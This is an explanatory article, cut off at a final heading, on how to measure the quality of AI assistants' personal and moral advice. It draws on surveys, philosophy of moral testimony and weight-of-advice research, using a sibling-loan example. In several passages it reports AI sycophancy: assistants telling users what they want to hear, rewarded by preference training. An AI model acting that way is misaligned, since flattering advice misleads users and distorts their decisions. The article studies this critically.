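# Measuring the quality of moral and practical advice given by AI assistants

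## What AI advice is and why its quality is hard to measure

Advice is a recommendation about what to do, or how to judge a situation, for someone who still has to decide. Telling someone that a bank charges 9% a year on personal loans only gives them information, while telling them to try the bank before they ask their sister is advice. Advice can be bad even if every fact behind it is true. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chat programs that run on large language models, which are systems that learn to continue text from huge amounts of it. They give both information and advice, often in the same paragraph.

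A woman's brother asks her for a £6,000 loan, and she asks an AI assistant whether to lend it. Part of her question is practical. She needs to know whether he will repay and whether she can afford the loss if he doesn't. If she lends the money, she will eventually find out whether he repays, and her bank statements largely show whether she could afford the loss. The other part is moral. She has to weigh what she owes a brother in trouble against what she owes the household that depends on her savings, and no later event will settle that. The two parts are also connected, because how much risk she ought to take for him depends on how big the risk is.

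### What people ask for

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, separates advice from information in a similar way. It starts from a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to roughly 639,000. A classifier picked out those in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, and left out requests for objective information or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, and, in the two categories that the sister's question touches, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

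Other counts differ because they use different categories. According to OpenAI's 2025 figures, quoted in *How2Everything* (2026), about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations are "how-to advice", but a how-to answer usually takes the goal as given. Someone who asks how to write a loan agreement, for example, has already decided to lend. The "practical guidance" category in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) is broader and includes tutoring and creative ideas. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) tracks a type of conversation closer to the loan question, in which someone attaches a personal disclosure to a concrete request. Among its 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, these conversations grew to a fifth or more of use over three years.

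*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what people want from such exchanges. It defines an "oracle" request as one that asks the model for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question. Its typology combines four tasks with two ways of asking, either for the verdict itself or for material that helps the user reach one. Here is how the resulting eight roles apply to the loan.

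| Task | Asking for the verdict | Asking for help in reaching one |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does he think I can't say no?" | Contextualizer: "Why might someone ask family before a bank?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I selfish if I refuse?" | Deliberator: "What would people weigh on each side?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I lend him the £6,000?" | Strategist: "What could I do short of lending all of it?" |
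| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write him a text saying no." | Editor: "Make my draft kinder." |

The team had a language model sort two sets of messages into these roles. The public set contained about 68,000 prompts from WildChat, whose users shared their ChatGPT transcripts in exchange for free access, and ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. The private set contained 140,834 messages that 52 people in the United States donated from their own chat histories, going back to December 2022.

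In both public collections, over 90% of prompts about understanding someone or judging right and wrong asked for a verdict. When people were choosing what to do, 44% of prompts in one collection and 45% in the other asked for a decision, and the rest asked for options. For the same donor, the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year, but verdict-seeking stayed flat as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because they asked for less ghost-writing. WildChat also showed no significant change in the overall share. The evidence for a growing habit comes from 52 people, and it is decent for personal questions but thin for chatbot use overall.

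About 18% of the WildChat prompts fell under one of the eight roles, but this is not a base rate because the researchers had already filtered the collection for messages with something personal or subjective in them. The model's labels are also imperfect. Its agreement with two human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.67 and 0.71, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.67. The model was least reliable on the interpreter role. Of 30 messages it labelled that way, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14.

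People often misremember how they use AI assistants. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they most often gave the assistant. Decision-maker ranked third in what they reported but first in what they had typed. Surveys rely on this kind of memory, so they may undercount requests for a decision.

Even so, many survey respondents report using chatbots for advice or support. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% turned to it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. An Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults, released by the Social Market Foundation in October 2026, found that 21% used chatbots for personal guidance. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice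 among many users*, 54% of those users found chatbots more helpful than their family and friends. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter of adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and that nearly everyone who gets health information this way finds it at least somewhat helpful.

These polls measure whether users thought the advice was helpful. That is weak evidence of the advice's quality, because someone who got a confident but wrong answer and hasn't found out yet will also call it helpful.

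### The text, the use and the outcome

A researcher can measure the text of the advice, what the person does with it, and what happens afterwards. If a woman asks whether to lend her brother money, the researcher can mark the text of the answer on, for instance, whether it raised the question of her savings. Uptake is how far her decision or belief moves towards the advice. Psychologists often express it as weight of advice, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. High uptake isn't good in itself, because using advice well means taking the good and leaving the bad. The outcome includes whether the money comes back, whether the rent gets paid, and whether her brother still comes to dinner.

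Any one of these can go well while the other two go badly. Suppose the assistant recommends lending only £2,000, which she could afford to lose, and putting the terms in writing. That advice is sound, given what she typed. But she lends the full £6,000 with only a verbal agreement, he never repays, and she falls behind on the rent.

Now suppose the assistant recommends borrowing the whole £6,000 on her credit card and lending it to him. She spots the flaw and doesn't do it. He loses his van, and his work with it, and they stop speaking. She handled bad advice well, but the result was still miserable. In another version she follows the advice, he lands a contract, and he pays her back by spring. Everyone is happy with the result, even though the advice was just as bad and she was wrong to take it.

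Experiments have also found gaps of this kind. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed their decisions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK trial in which 75% of participants said they followed the advice, with no gain in well-being.

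Most data sources cover only one of three things: the advice itself, whether the user followed it, and what happened as a result. Chat logs contain the advice, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, they often don't show whether the user followed it, and the consequences may not appear within a single conversation. Existing methods for studying reliance on AI mostly assume a task with a checkable answer, such as coding, where following a wrong output is plainly a mistake. Anthropic's analysts likewise could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

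If the sister refuses the loan, nobody learns whether her brother would have repaid it. Anyone who scores advice by counting repaid loans sees only the cases where someone lent the money, and people lend more readily to brothers they already trust. A high repayment rate could therefore come from good advice or simply from the brothers' reliability.

### What preference training rewards

Developers train assistants largely on judgements of the text. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. The developers then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and someone picks the better answer in each pair. From many such picks a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

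1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of comparisons. Finally the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the pairs directly.

An AI model can also judge advice. To improve relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for the model.

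Human judges usually choose between answers after reading them, before anyone has acted on the advice. Their choices can therefore reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An experiment on interpersonal advice, summarised by Stanford University (2026), found that people who got overly agreeable answers became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, yet still preferred the agreeable AI. A developer who trained a model on those preferences alone would get more overly agreeable answers.

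People's preferences also depend on how the researcher asks the question. Cheng and colleagues retrained four small models to give fewer verdicts, then showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the retrained version. When asked which answer they would prefer, people chose the retrained model's 46% of the time. A separate group, told to imagine wanting to reason about the situation and form their own interpretation, chose it 53% of the time. The difference between the groups is modest but statistically significant, although 53% on its own is not distinguishable from chance. The answers came from the same pool in both groups and only the instruction differed, so a model trained on people's preferences would learn to give different answers depending on the instruction they received.

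### Accuracy, calibration, precision and specificity

Suppose the sister gets this reply: "I'm 80% sure he will repay in 11 months. Ring him on Tuesday." It sounds like something a good adviser would say, and there are four separate things to check.

A claim is accurate if it is true, so this one is accurate if the last of the money arrives in month 11. Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out true. If it gives 80% confidence to a hundred claims, about eighty should be true. One loan isn't enough to measure calibration, because even a well-calibrated assistant will be wrong on about one in five of those claims. A well-calibrated answer can also be useless. If seven in ten loans between siblings were repaid in full, an assistant that told every user "70%" would be well calibrated, but the sister would learn nothing about her own brother.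 Both measures also apply only to claims that events can confirm or refute. An assistant can say "You owe him this" just as confidently, but we can't check that claim by seeing whether the loan is repaid.

A claim is more precise when it leaves fewer possibilities open. "He will repay in 11 months" is more precise than "He will repay within three years", which is more likely to be true because it leaves more open. Repaying £6,000 at £550 a month takes 11 payments, but whether the brother will make them all on time is a forecast about a man whom the assistant knows only from a few lines by his sister. Without more evidence, predicting repayment to the month is false precision, which means making a claim narrower than the adviser's evidence supports.

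Specificity is how concretely the advice describes an action, whether or not the action is right. "Ring him on Tuesday" is specific because it gives a person, a means and a day. It predicts nothing, so it can't turn out false, and an adviser can be this specific without evidence about the brother's finances. It may still be a poor step, for example if she ought to talk to her partner first. "Have a chat with him at some point" is less specific, but no more or less wise.

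People easily confuse the two because a date and a number both sound like knowledge. A rater told to reward "concrete" answers would credit both the Tuesday and the 11 months. A reason to ring soon is enough to support the Tuesday, but supporting the 11 months requires a payslip, a list of his debts and some history of what he did with the last loan.

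## Deciding what counts as good advice

An evaluator has to decide what makes advice good before marking any of it. Suppose the sister describes her savings, her rent and her brother's van to three assistants. The first answers, "Lend him £2,000 and put it in writing." The second writes a thoughtful page on what she owes her brother and her household, then recommends lending the whole £6,000. The third makes no recommendation, but asks what she would do if the money never came back and whether her partner knows about the request. Each reply is the best by some reasonable standard.

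### Five standards

The simplest standard is a known correct answer. Parts of the loan question have one, such as how many monthly payments would clear the debt, but "Should I lend it?" does not. An evaluator who insists on an answer key will therefore grade only the arithmetic and misreport the result as a score for advice. None of the three replies contains any arithmetic, so this standard can't rank them.

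Advice can also be good because it offers the best expected result given the person's own goals. The evaluator lists the person's options, estimates how likely each result is, and weighs the results by how much she cares about them. This works for most practical decisions, but it needs probabilities and values she probably never gave the assistant. With the figures in the worked case below, the one-sentence reply scores highest. The evaluator takes her goals as given, which is a weakness when the goals are the problem. For example, if she cared only about her savings, the highest-scoring advice might be to refuse and invent an excuse.

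Another option is to ask experts. A debt adviser might back the £2,000, while a family therapist might prefer the questions. Expert judgement is most useful when the experts know the case, mostly agree, and have seen how similar cases turned out. A debt adviser may well have that experience with loans, but there are no accredited experts in what a sister owes her brother. Even if a panel agreed, it might be only because its members had the same training.

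An evaluator can instead grade the reasoning by checking whether the reply raises the considerations that matter, gets the facts right, and reaches a conclusion that follows. This is easy to do because it requires only the text, and rubrics for moral advice often work this way. The page-long reply does best by this measure, at least until its last line. It explains both of her obligations well, but following it would put her rent at risk. The one-sentence reply would score close to zero, even though it gives her the safer plan.

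The remaining standard is how the advice affects the person's own understanding. The evaluator has to test her after the conversation, for instance by asking her to explain what makes the full loan risky. The reply that consists of questions could do best, because she has to work out the answer herself. It could also fail completely, since she may have only until five o'clock to tell her brother, or she may be able to answer both questions and still not know what to do.

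The definition of good advice matters most when a developer uses it to train an assistant. Rewarding only expected results would probably lead to bare instructions, and rewarding reasons would lead to essays. Rewarding understanding would lead the assistant to ask questions, even when people urgently need a recommendation.

### What the adviser could know at the time

An adviser can use only what they know or could find out, so good advice can still lead to a bad result. Suppose, in the loan example, that there is a 20% chance the brother never repays anything. Helping him keep his van permanently is worth £2,400 to the sister, and helping him keep it for a few more months, which would take £2,000, is worth £1,400. She could afford to lose £2,000, but losing £6,000 would put her behind on the rent, and she would pay a further £3,000 to avoid that.

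| Option | If he repays | If he never repays | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend £6,000 | +£2,400 | −£6,600 | +£600 |
| Lend £2,000 | +£1,400 | −£600 | +£1,000 |
| Refuse | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Expected value weights each result by its probability, so lending £6,000 comes to 0.8 × £2,400 − 0.2 × £6,600 = £600. Lending £2,000 is the best choice, and the one-sentence reply is good advice. She follows it, he never pays, and she ends up £600 worse off than if she had refused.

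If he had repaid, the same advice would have looked second-best, because lending all £6,000 would have brought her more. So an evaluator who compared each piece of advice with the best option in hindsight would never give full marks to lending £2,000, even though it has the highest expected value. The exact odds matter little, since lending £2,000 remains the best choice for any chance of default between about 14% and 70%. Her finances matter more, because if she could lose £6,000 and still pay the rent, lending all of it would have the highest expected value, at £1,200.

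People judging a decision find it hard to ignore the result, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave that decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but still rated decisions higher when they had turned out well.

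The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so a later experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the guaranteed $200. They rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

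Two of the experiments come close to judging an adviser. In the first, an undecided patient asked a physician for advice, and the physician knew the patient would take it. Raters predicted the physician's future competence about three points lower on a 100-point scale after bad results, even though these raters had said results shouldn't affect the prediction. In the second, students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose card decks for them, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after losing on the unknown deck than after winning, so the classmate who lost had reasoned better. Yet 13 of the 29 students who saw the classmate win became more willing to hand over the choice, and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the classmate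 lose, three became more willing and 12 less.

The samples were small, but the main finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect, and still raised them by 0.64 among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count. The evidence is weaker for ratings of how ethical a decision was. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a repeat of one such experiment, whose main analysis did not confirm the original result.

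Results can still be fair evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something from the outcome, and that people can learn the odds from the outcomes of many similar decisions. An evaluator of AI advice usually has the whole conversation, and so has less need to guess what information the assistant had. The evaluator could still learn whether lending £2,000 was a good decision from the results of a thousand similar loans, because the average result would be close to the expected value.

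What an adviser could have known includes what they could have learned by asking. An assistant that recommends the full loan without asking about her savings is equally at fault whether or not her brother repays it. Baron and Hershey note that "you should have found out more" is as true after a good result as after a bad one. People are just more likely to think of it after a bad one.

### What recipients look for

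The sister will judge the advice too. Communication researchers have studied what people in her position respond to, and advice response theory brings their findings together. Three of its criteria concern the recommended action: whether it would solve the problem (efficacy), whether the person could do it (feasibility), and whether it is free of serious drawbacks (absence of limitations). Researchers later added confirmation, or whether the advice matches what the person already planned to do. The theory also covers how polite the advice is and what the recipient thinks of the adviser.

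In *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends*, MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2016) had pairs of friends talk for up to 15 minutes about a real problem one of them had. The 244 students who got advice rated it straight afterwards. Their ratings of the recommended action strongly predicted whether they intended to follow it. After allowing for politeness and the friend's traits, a rise of one standard deviation in those ratings went with a rise of 0.75 standard deviations in intention. But when the students rated the overall quality of the advice, politeness was the strong predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.71, and their ratings of the action had no significant effect.

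The politeness and content ratings were closely correlated, at 0.73, so their effects are hard to separate, and it is too early to conclude that people can't tell good advice from good manners. Vu, Li and High (2025) pooled the research in *Advice Response Theory* and found a milder version of the same pattern. Content had more influence on the intention to act than on rated quality, while politeness and the adviser's traits had more influence on rated quality and on how well people felt able to cope.

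Efficacy, feasibility and freedom from drawbacks are sensible things to want from advice, but the questionnaires measure the recipient's beliefs about them. A typical item is "I thought the advised action could solve my difficulties", and nobody checks whether it could. If the sister has already decided to lend the £6,000, a reply that recommends lending it will seem effective, because it saves the van, and feasible, because she has the money. It will also score well on "The advised action is something I had already planned to do", an item that favours sycophantic assistants. These ratings help predict whether she will accept the advice. To measure its merit, someone who has seen her budget would need to answer the same questions about the action.

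### What she would want if she knew more

Recipients judge advice with whatever knowledge and mood they have at the time. Ideal-adviser theories in philosophy instead use the judgment of an idealized version of the same person. Peter Railton holds that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want the actual person to want, given that person's position. Michael Smith similarly holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what their fully rational self would advise. In both theories, the adviser has to allow for the actual person's weaknesses. For example, a calmer version of a woman might be able to refuse her brother face to face, but if she knows that the actual woman gives in whenever he looks hurt, she would advise her to refuse him by phone.

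In a review, Norlin (1995) summarises two objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati to theories that define a person's good by what a fully informed, ideal adviser would want for her. One is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not care about what her adviser wants. Suppose she freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser would need empathy to understand how that feels to the friends. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

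Rosati also objects that such an adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing what kind of person to become. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to take on both characters, and it isn't clear that the adviser would still have a stable personality from which to prefer one life. This objection matters less for advice about a £6,000 loan than for advice about entering a monastery, but people do ask assistants about choices that would change who they are.

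Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the idea is troublesome but not that it is impossible. Rosati's objections also apply only to theories in which the adviser knows everything about the options, and Rosati might accept one in which the adviser knows everything the person herself could know. A related worry is that people have ideals that conflict with their current motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds by counting those ideals among the motives.

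Requiring full information creates another problem for anyone marking an assistant, because a fully informed adviser would know whether the brother was going to repay. In the worked case she would say "refuse", but no real adviser could have known that this was best. Rosati's "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, are a more usable standard. An evaluator could show the sister the advice again a few days later, before anyone knows whether the brother will repay, along with a household budget and the best case against the loan. Whether she would still want herself to follow it is a better guide than the rating she gave when she first read it.

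### Taking a moral view on trust

Knowing what is good for the sister doesn't settle what she owes her brother, and philosophers disagree about whether she should take anyone's word on that. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) calls a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "You ought to help him", pure moral testimony. Many people find it odd to trust someone's word about right and wrong, even though trusting it about an interest rate is fine. *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?* (Andow, 2020) found in an experiment that people think about the two kinds of claim differently.

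Hills explains the oddity by separating knowledge from understanding. If a reliable friend tells the sister that the full loan would be wrong, she may come to know this. To understand it, she has to grasp the reason, which might be that a default would cost her partner the rent money and he hasn't agreed to that risk. Hills describes this grasp as a set of six abilities. The sister can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can reach the verdict when told only the reason, and supply the reason when told only the verdict. She can also do these last two things in a similar case that she hasn't met before. These abilities come mostly from practice, so another person can't simply give them to her.

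Understanding helps with future decisions, but Hills thinks it also affects the worth of the present one. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because someone else said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but doesn't act for the reasons that make the action right.

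*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) uses an everyday case to defend relying on other people's moral judgement. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's parents have offered what they can, which covers less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents for more. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and few people would object. The couple have good reason to doubt their own view, because they stand to gain if the answer is yes. Sliwa also argues that some people are better at spotting unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray, and that it makes sense to rely on them.

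Hills accepts moral advice when people use it to guide their own thinking. Sliwa replies that more thinking can be the wrong response. If the sister asked for advice because she doubted her own impartiality, reconsidering the advice gives her a chance to talk herself out of it. That seems right to me, provided the adviser doesn't share her bias.

 An assistant has heard only her side of the story, and a sycophantic one will hand her own view back to her.

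Sliwa does set limits on trust. There is something wrong with someone who has to phone a friend to find out whether to save a drowning child or an expensive suit, but the problem is that they don't know, and asking is the best thing they can do. On a controversial question, such as whether eating meat is wrong, one friend's word is weak evidence, because an equally thoughtful friend might have said the opposite. The same is true of one expert's opinion when half the experts call a painting a Monet and the other half call it a fake. How much to risk for a grown-up brother may well be a controversial question too. Sliwa also describes a woman with no confidence in herself who leaves every moral decision to her husband, and argues that she is handing over her decisions rather than taking advice. A single chat log rarely shows which of the two a user is doing.

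The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills called it "unacceptable" for mature adults to refuse to think moral questions through for themselves. By 2013 Hills held that relying on testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes better, for instance for people whose own judgement would mislead them. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, similarly argues that the value of understanding doesn't show that anyone would do better to ignore reliable testimony. The two sides still disagree about how much is missing when a person has the right verdict but can't see why it is right.

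That dispute leads to different tests of an assistant. If a reliable verdict is enough, an evaluator can check whether the assistant gave the sister the right one and how often it gets similar questions right. If understanding matters too, the evaluator has to test the sister, and Hills's six abilities could serve as the basis for the questions. She would explain in her own words what makes the full loan wrong, then say what a colleague who wants to put a couple's joint savings into a friend's café ought to do, and why. The evaluator would also put the same questions to a comparison group that had received no advice, to see how much people could explain anyway. The one-sentence reply could give the right verdict and still leave her unable to answer these questions.

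Sliwa's later *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* suggests an intermediate test. It treats moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and criticises Hills for focusing too narrowly on the ability to give explanations and draw conclusions. On that view, the test would give more weight to the sister's verdict on the café than to her explanation of it.

All of these tests require some view of the right answer. Hills holds that people can understand why something is true only if it is true. So if the sister didn't have to lend everything, but explained fluently why she did, she would fail too. Whoever marks her answers has to decide what she ought to do, or find a rubric that can reward competent moral reasoning without settling that question.

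## Measuring how far people move towards advice

Measuring how far people move towards advice is easier than testing their moral understanding, because a researcher needs to know only what a person thought before and after the advice. Psychologists usually do this with an experiment called the judge-adviser system. The "judge", who has to make the decision, answers a question with a number, such as the weight of a man in a photograph, then sees an adviser's answer and gives a final one. Researchers often pay judges for accuracy so that they have a reason to revise.

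*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies, 82% of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, the judge gets unrequested advice from an anonymous stranger, and the whole process takes a few minutes.

Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

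Suppose the sister first guesses that her brother will take 40 weeks to repay the loan. The assistant says 60, and she settles on 48. She has moved 8 weeks out of a possible 20, so her weight of advice is 0.4.

### Where the formula misleads

If the assistant had also said 40 weeks, the formula would divide by zero. If it had said 41 and she had moved to 44 for some other reason, her weight of advice would be 4. Researchers therefore choose a cut-off and drop cases in which the advice is closer than that to the first estimate.

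Advice can affect people even when it agrees with what they already think. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very near to or very far from their own estimate. When the advice was near, they often kept their first estimate but became more confident in it. A weight of zero can therefore mean that the sister ignored the assistant or that she took its answer as confirmation. Asking how confident she is before and after the advice would distinguish the two.

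The final estimate can also fall outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. If the sister moved from 40 weeks to 70, her weight would be 1.5, and if she moved to 35, it would be −0.25. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) followed common practice by counting every value above 1 as 1 and every value below 0 as 0. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating the average, but it treats someone who moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

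The measured weight on advice also depends on how the rounds are averaged. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people on a university course make forecasts for a fictional city, such as how many businesses would apply for a grant. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds for each label, they got 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. When they averaged each person's weights first, they got 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The city's AI moved from highest to lowest because fitting a single weight gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first estimate. Neither ranking is strong evidence about the effect of the labels,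 since the differences were within the margin of error and each label came with different questions in a fixed order.

The average weight of advice also describes few of the people in a study. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) shows that individual weights cluster at 0 and at 1, with a third group in between. It models this as a two-step process in which people first decline the advice, adopt it outright or decide to compromise, and then, only if they compromise, decide how far to move. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applies a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common strategy overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied a great deal, and in some of them, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

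### The best weight

Weight of advice shows how far someone moved, but not how far they should have moved. There is a standard answer for the simplest case, in which neither the judge's estimates nor the adviser's run too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. Let σ(self) and σ(adviser) be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two errors. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the final estimate is (1 − *w*) times the first estimate plus *w* times the advice. Its expected squared error is

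(1 − *w*)² σ²(self) + *w*² σ²(adviser).

As *w* rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − *w*) σ²(self) + 2*w* σ²(adviser) = 0,

and solving for *w* gives the best weight:

*w* = σ²(self) / (σ²(self) + σ²(adviser)).

Suppose the sister's estimates are typically off by 20 weeks and the assistant's by 10. The best weight is then 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The table shows the typical error of her final estimate at several weights, for this assistant and for one no more accurate than she is.

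| Weight of advice | Assistant off by 10 weeks | Assistant off by 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.37 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 16.5 |
| 1 (adopts it) | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With the better assistant, a weight of 0.8 leaves an error of about 8.9 weeks, smaller than she or the assistant would make alone. A weight of 0.37, about what people give in experiments, leaves an error of 13.1 weeks, larger than if she had copied the assistant's answer. With an assistant no better than she is, a weight of 0.37 leaves an error only half a week larger than the best weight would. Giving advice too little weight is therefore a serious mistake mainly when the adviser is much more accurate than the judge.

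Because weights cluster at 0 and 1, a researcher who reports only the average can also miss differences in accuracy. If a hundred people in the sister's position all move 37% of the way towards the advice, their typical error is 13.1 weeks. If 37 of them adopt the advice and 63 ignore it, the average weight is still 0.37, but the typical error is 17 weeks.

Liu and Sinchaisri use the same formula to describe what a judge believes. In their model, people weigh advice by how precise they think it is, which may be only weakly related to its actual precision. If the sister gives the assistant a weight of 0.37, she is acting as if its estimates were typically off by 26 weeks instead of 10.

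The assumptions behind the formula often fail when someone asks an AI assistant for advice. The assistant knows her brother only through what she typed, so if she is too hopeful about his income, both estimates will be too hopeful. If their errors are 20 and 10 weeks, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the assistant's estimate rises to 1 because hers adds nothing to it, and the remaining error is 10 weeks instead of 8.9. Shared bias is worse, because no weight can remove it. Yaniv et al. (2012) note that averaging several sources reduces random error, but the average should settle on the truth only if the bias is small or zero.

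The moral part of her question has no best weight. A researcher could ask her to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to refuse, then show her the assistant's rating and calculate how far she moved towards it. But the formula for the best weight depends on the size of each party's errors, which nobody can measure without a correct rating for comparison.

### Why people stick to their own estimates

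People generally give advice less weight than would make them most accurate, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. This description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight. Age, gender and cultural individualism made no difference.

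Researchers usually compare the weight people give to advice with 50%, which is the best weight when the adviser is exactly as accurate as the judge. People come close to this for advisers who sound good, giving them 48%, but that is too low if those advisers really are better than the judge. The meta-analysis also found that, when the description was neutral, people gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with a definite answer. Most personal questions are uncertain, so weights from laboratory quizzes may understate how far people move towards advice about their own lives.

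One explanation for egocentric discounting is that having an opinion makes it harder to use other people's. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining the estimates of others. They had received the same feedback on the accuracy of past judgements in both tasks, so the difference wasn't simply due to ignorance of the adviser's record. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* found that suspending their own judgement until they had seen other people's opinions made people less egocentric and more accurate when estimating the calories in foods.

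The judge-adviser experiment makes everyone commit to a first estimate, but many people ask an assistant because they don't have one. A woman who has no idea how long her brother will take to repay may adopt the assistant's 60 weeks, and an experiment that first made her write down a guess would underestimate the assistant's influence on her. Without that guess, though, the researcher can't measure how far she moved. Researchers can instead ask a separate group of similar people for estimates without advice, and compare their answers with those of the people who got advice.

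Egocentric discounting may also be more sensible than it looks in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a psychology thesis, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits from everyday life, where trusting too easily can be harmful. Outside the laboratory, advisers can be careless or self-interested.

The formula for the best weight supports this argument. Suppose the assistant is usually off by 10 weeks, but one answer in ten is careless and off by 60, and the sister can't tell which. Its average squared error is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 450, and the best weight falls from 0.8 to 400 / 850, or 0.47. For a self-interested adviser whose estimates lean 20 weeks in a direction she can't predict, the best weight would be 0.44. A modest amount of carelessness or bias is therefore enough to justify roughly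 the weights people give.

The thesis also tested whether people adjust for an adviser's motives. Participants guessed the dates of events and got advice from two advisers whose answers came from the same random process. The instructions described one adviser as always trying to help and the other as sometimes trying to mislead. Even when participants judged a piece of advice to be honest, they gave it a weight of 0.48 if it came from the suspect adviser, compared with 0.67 if it came from the helpful one. The experiment had only 17 usable participants, but it replicated the result of an earlier one. It shows that people give advice less weight when they are warned about the adviser, but not that general distrust of strangers explains egocentric discounting in ordinary experiments, where nobody is trying to mislead them.

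### Advice from algorithms and advice from people

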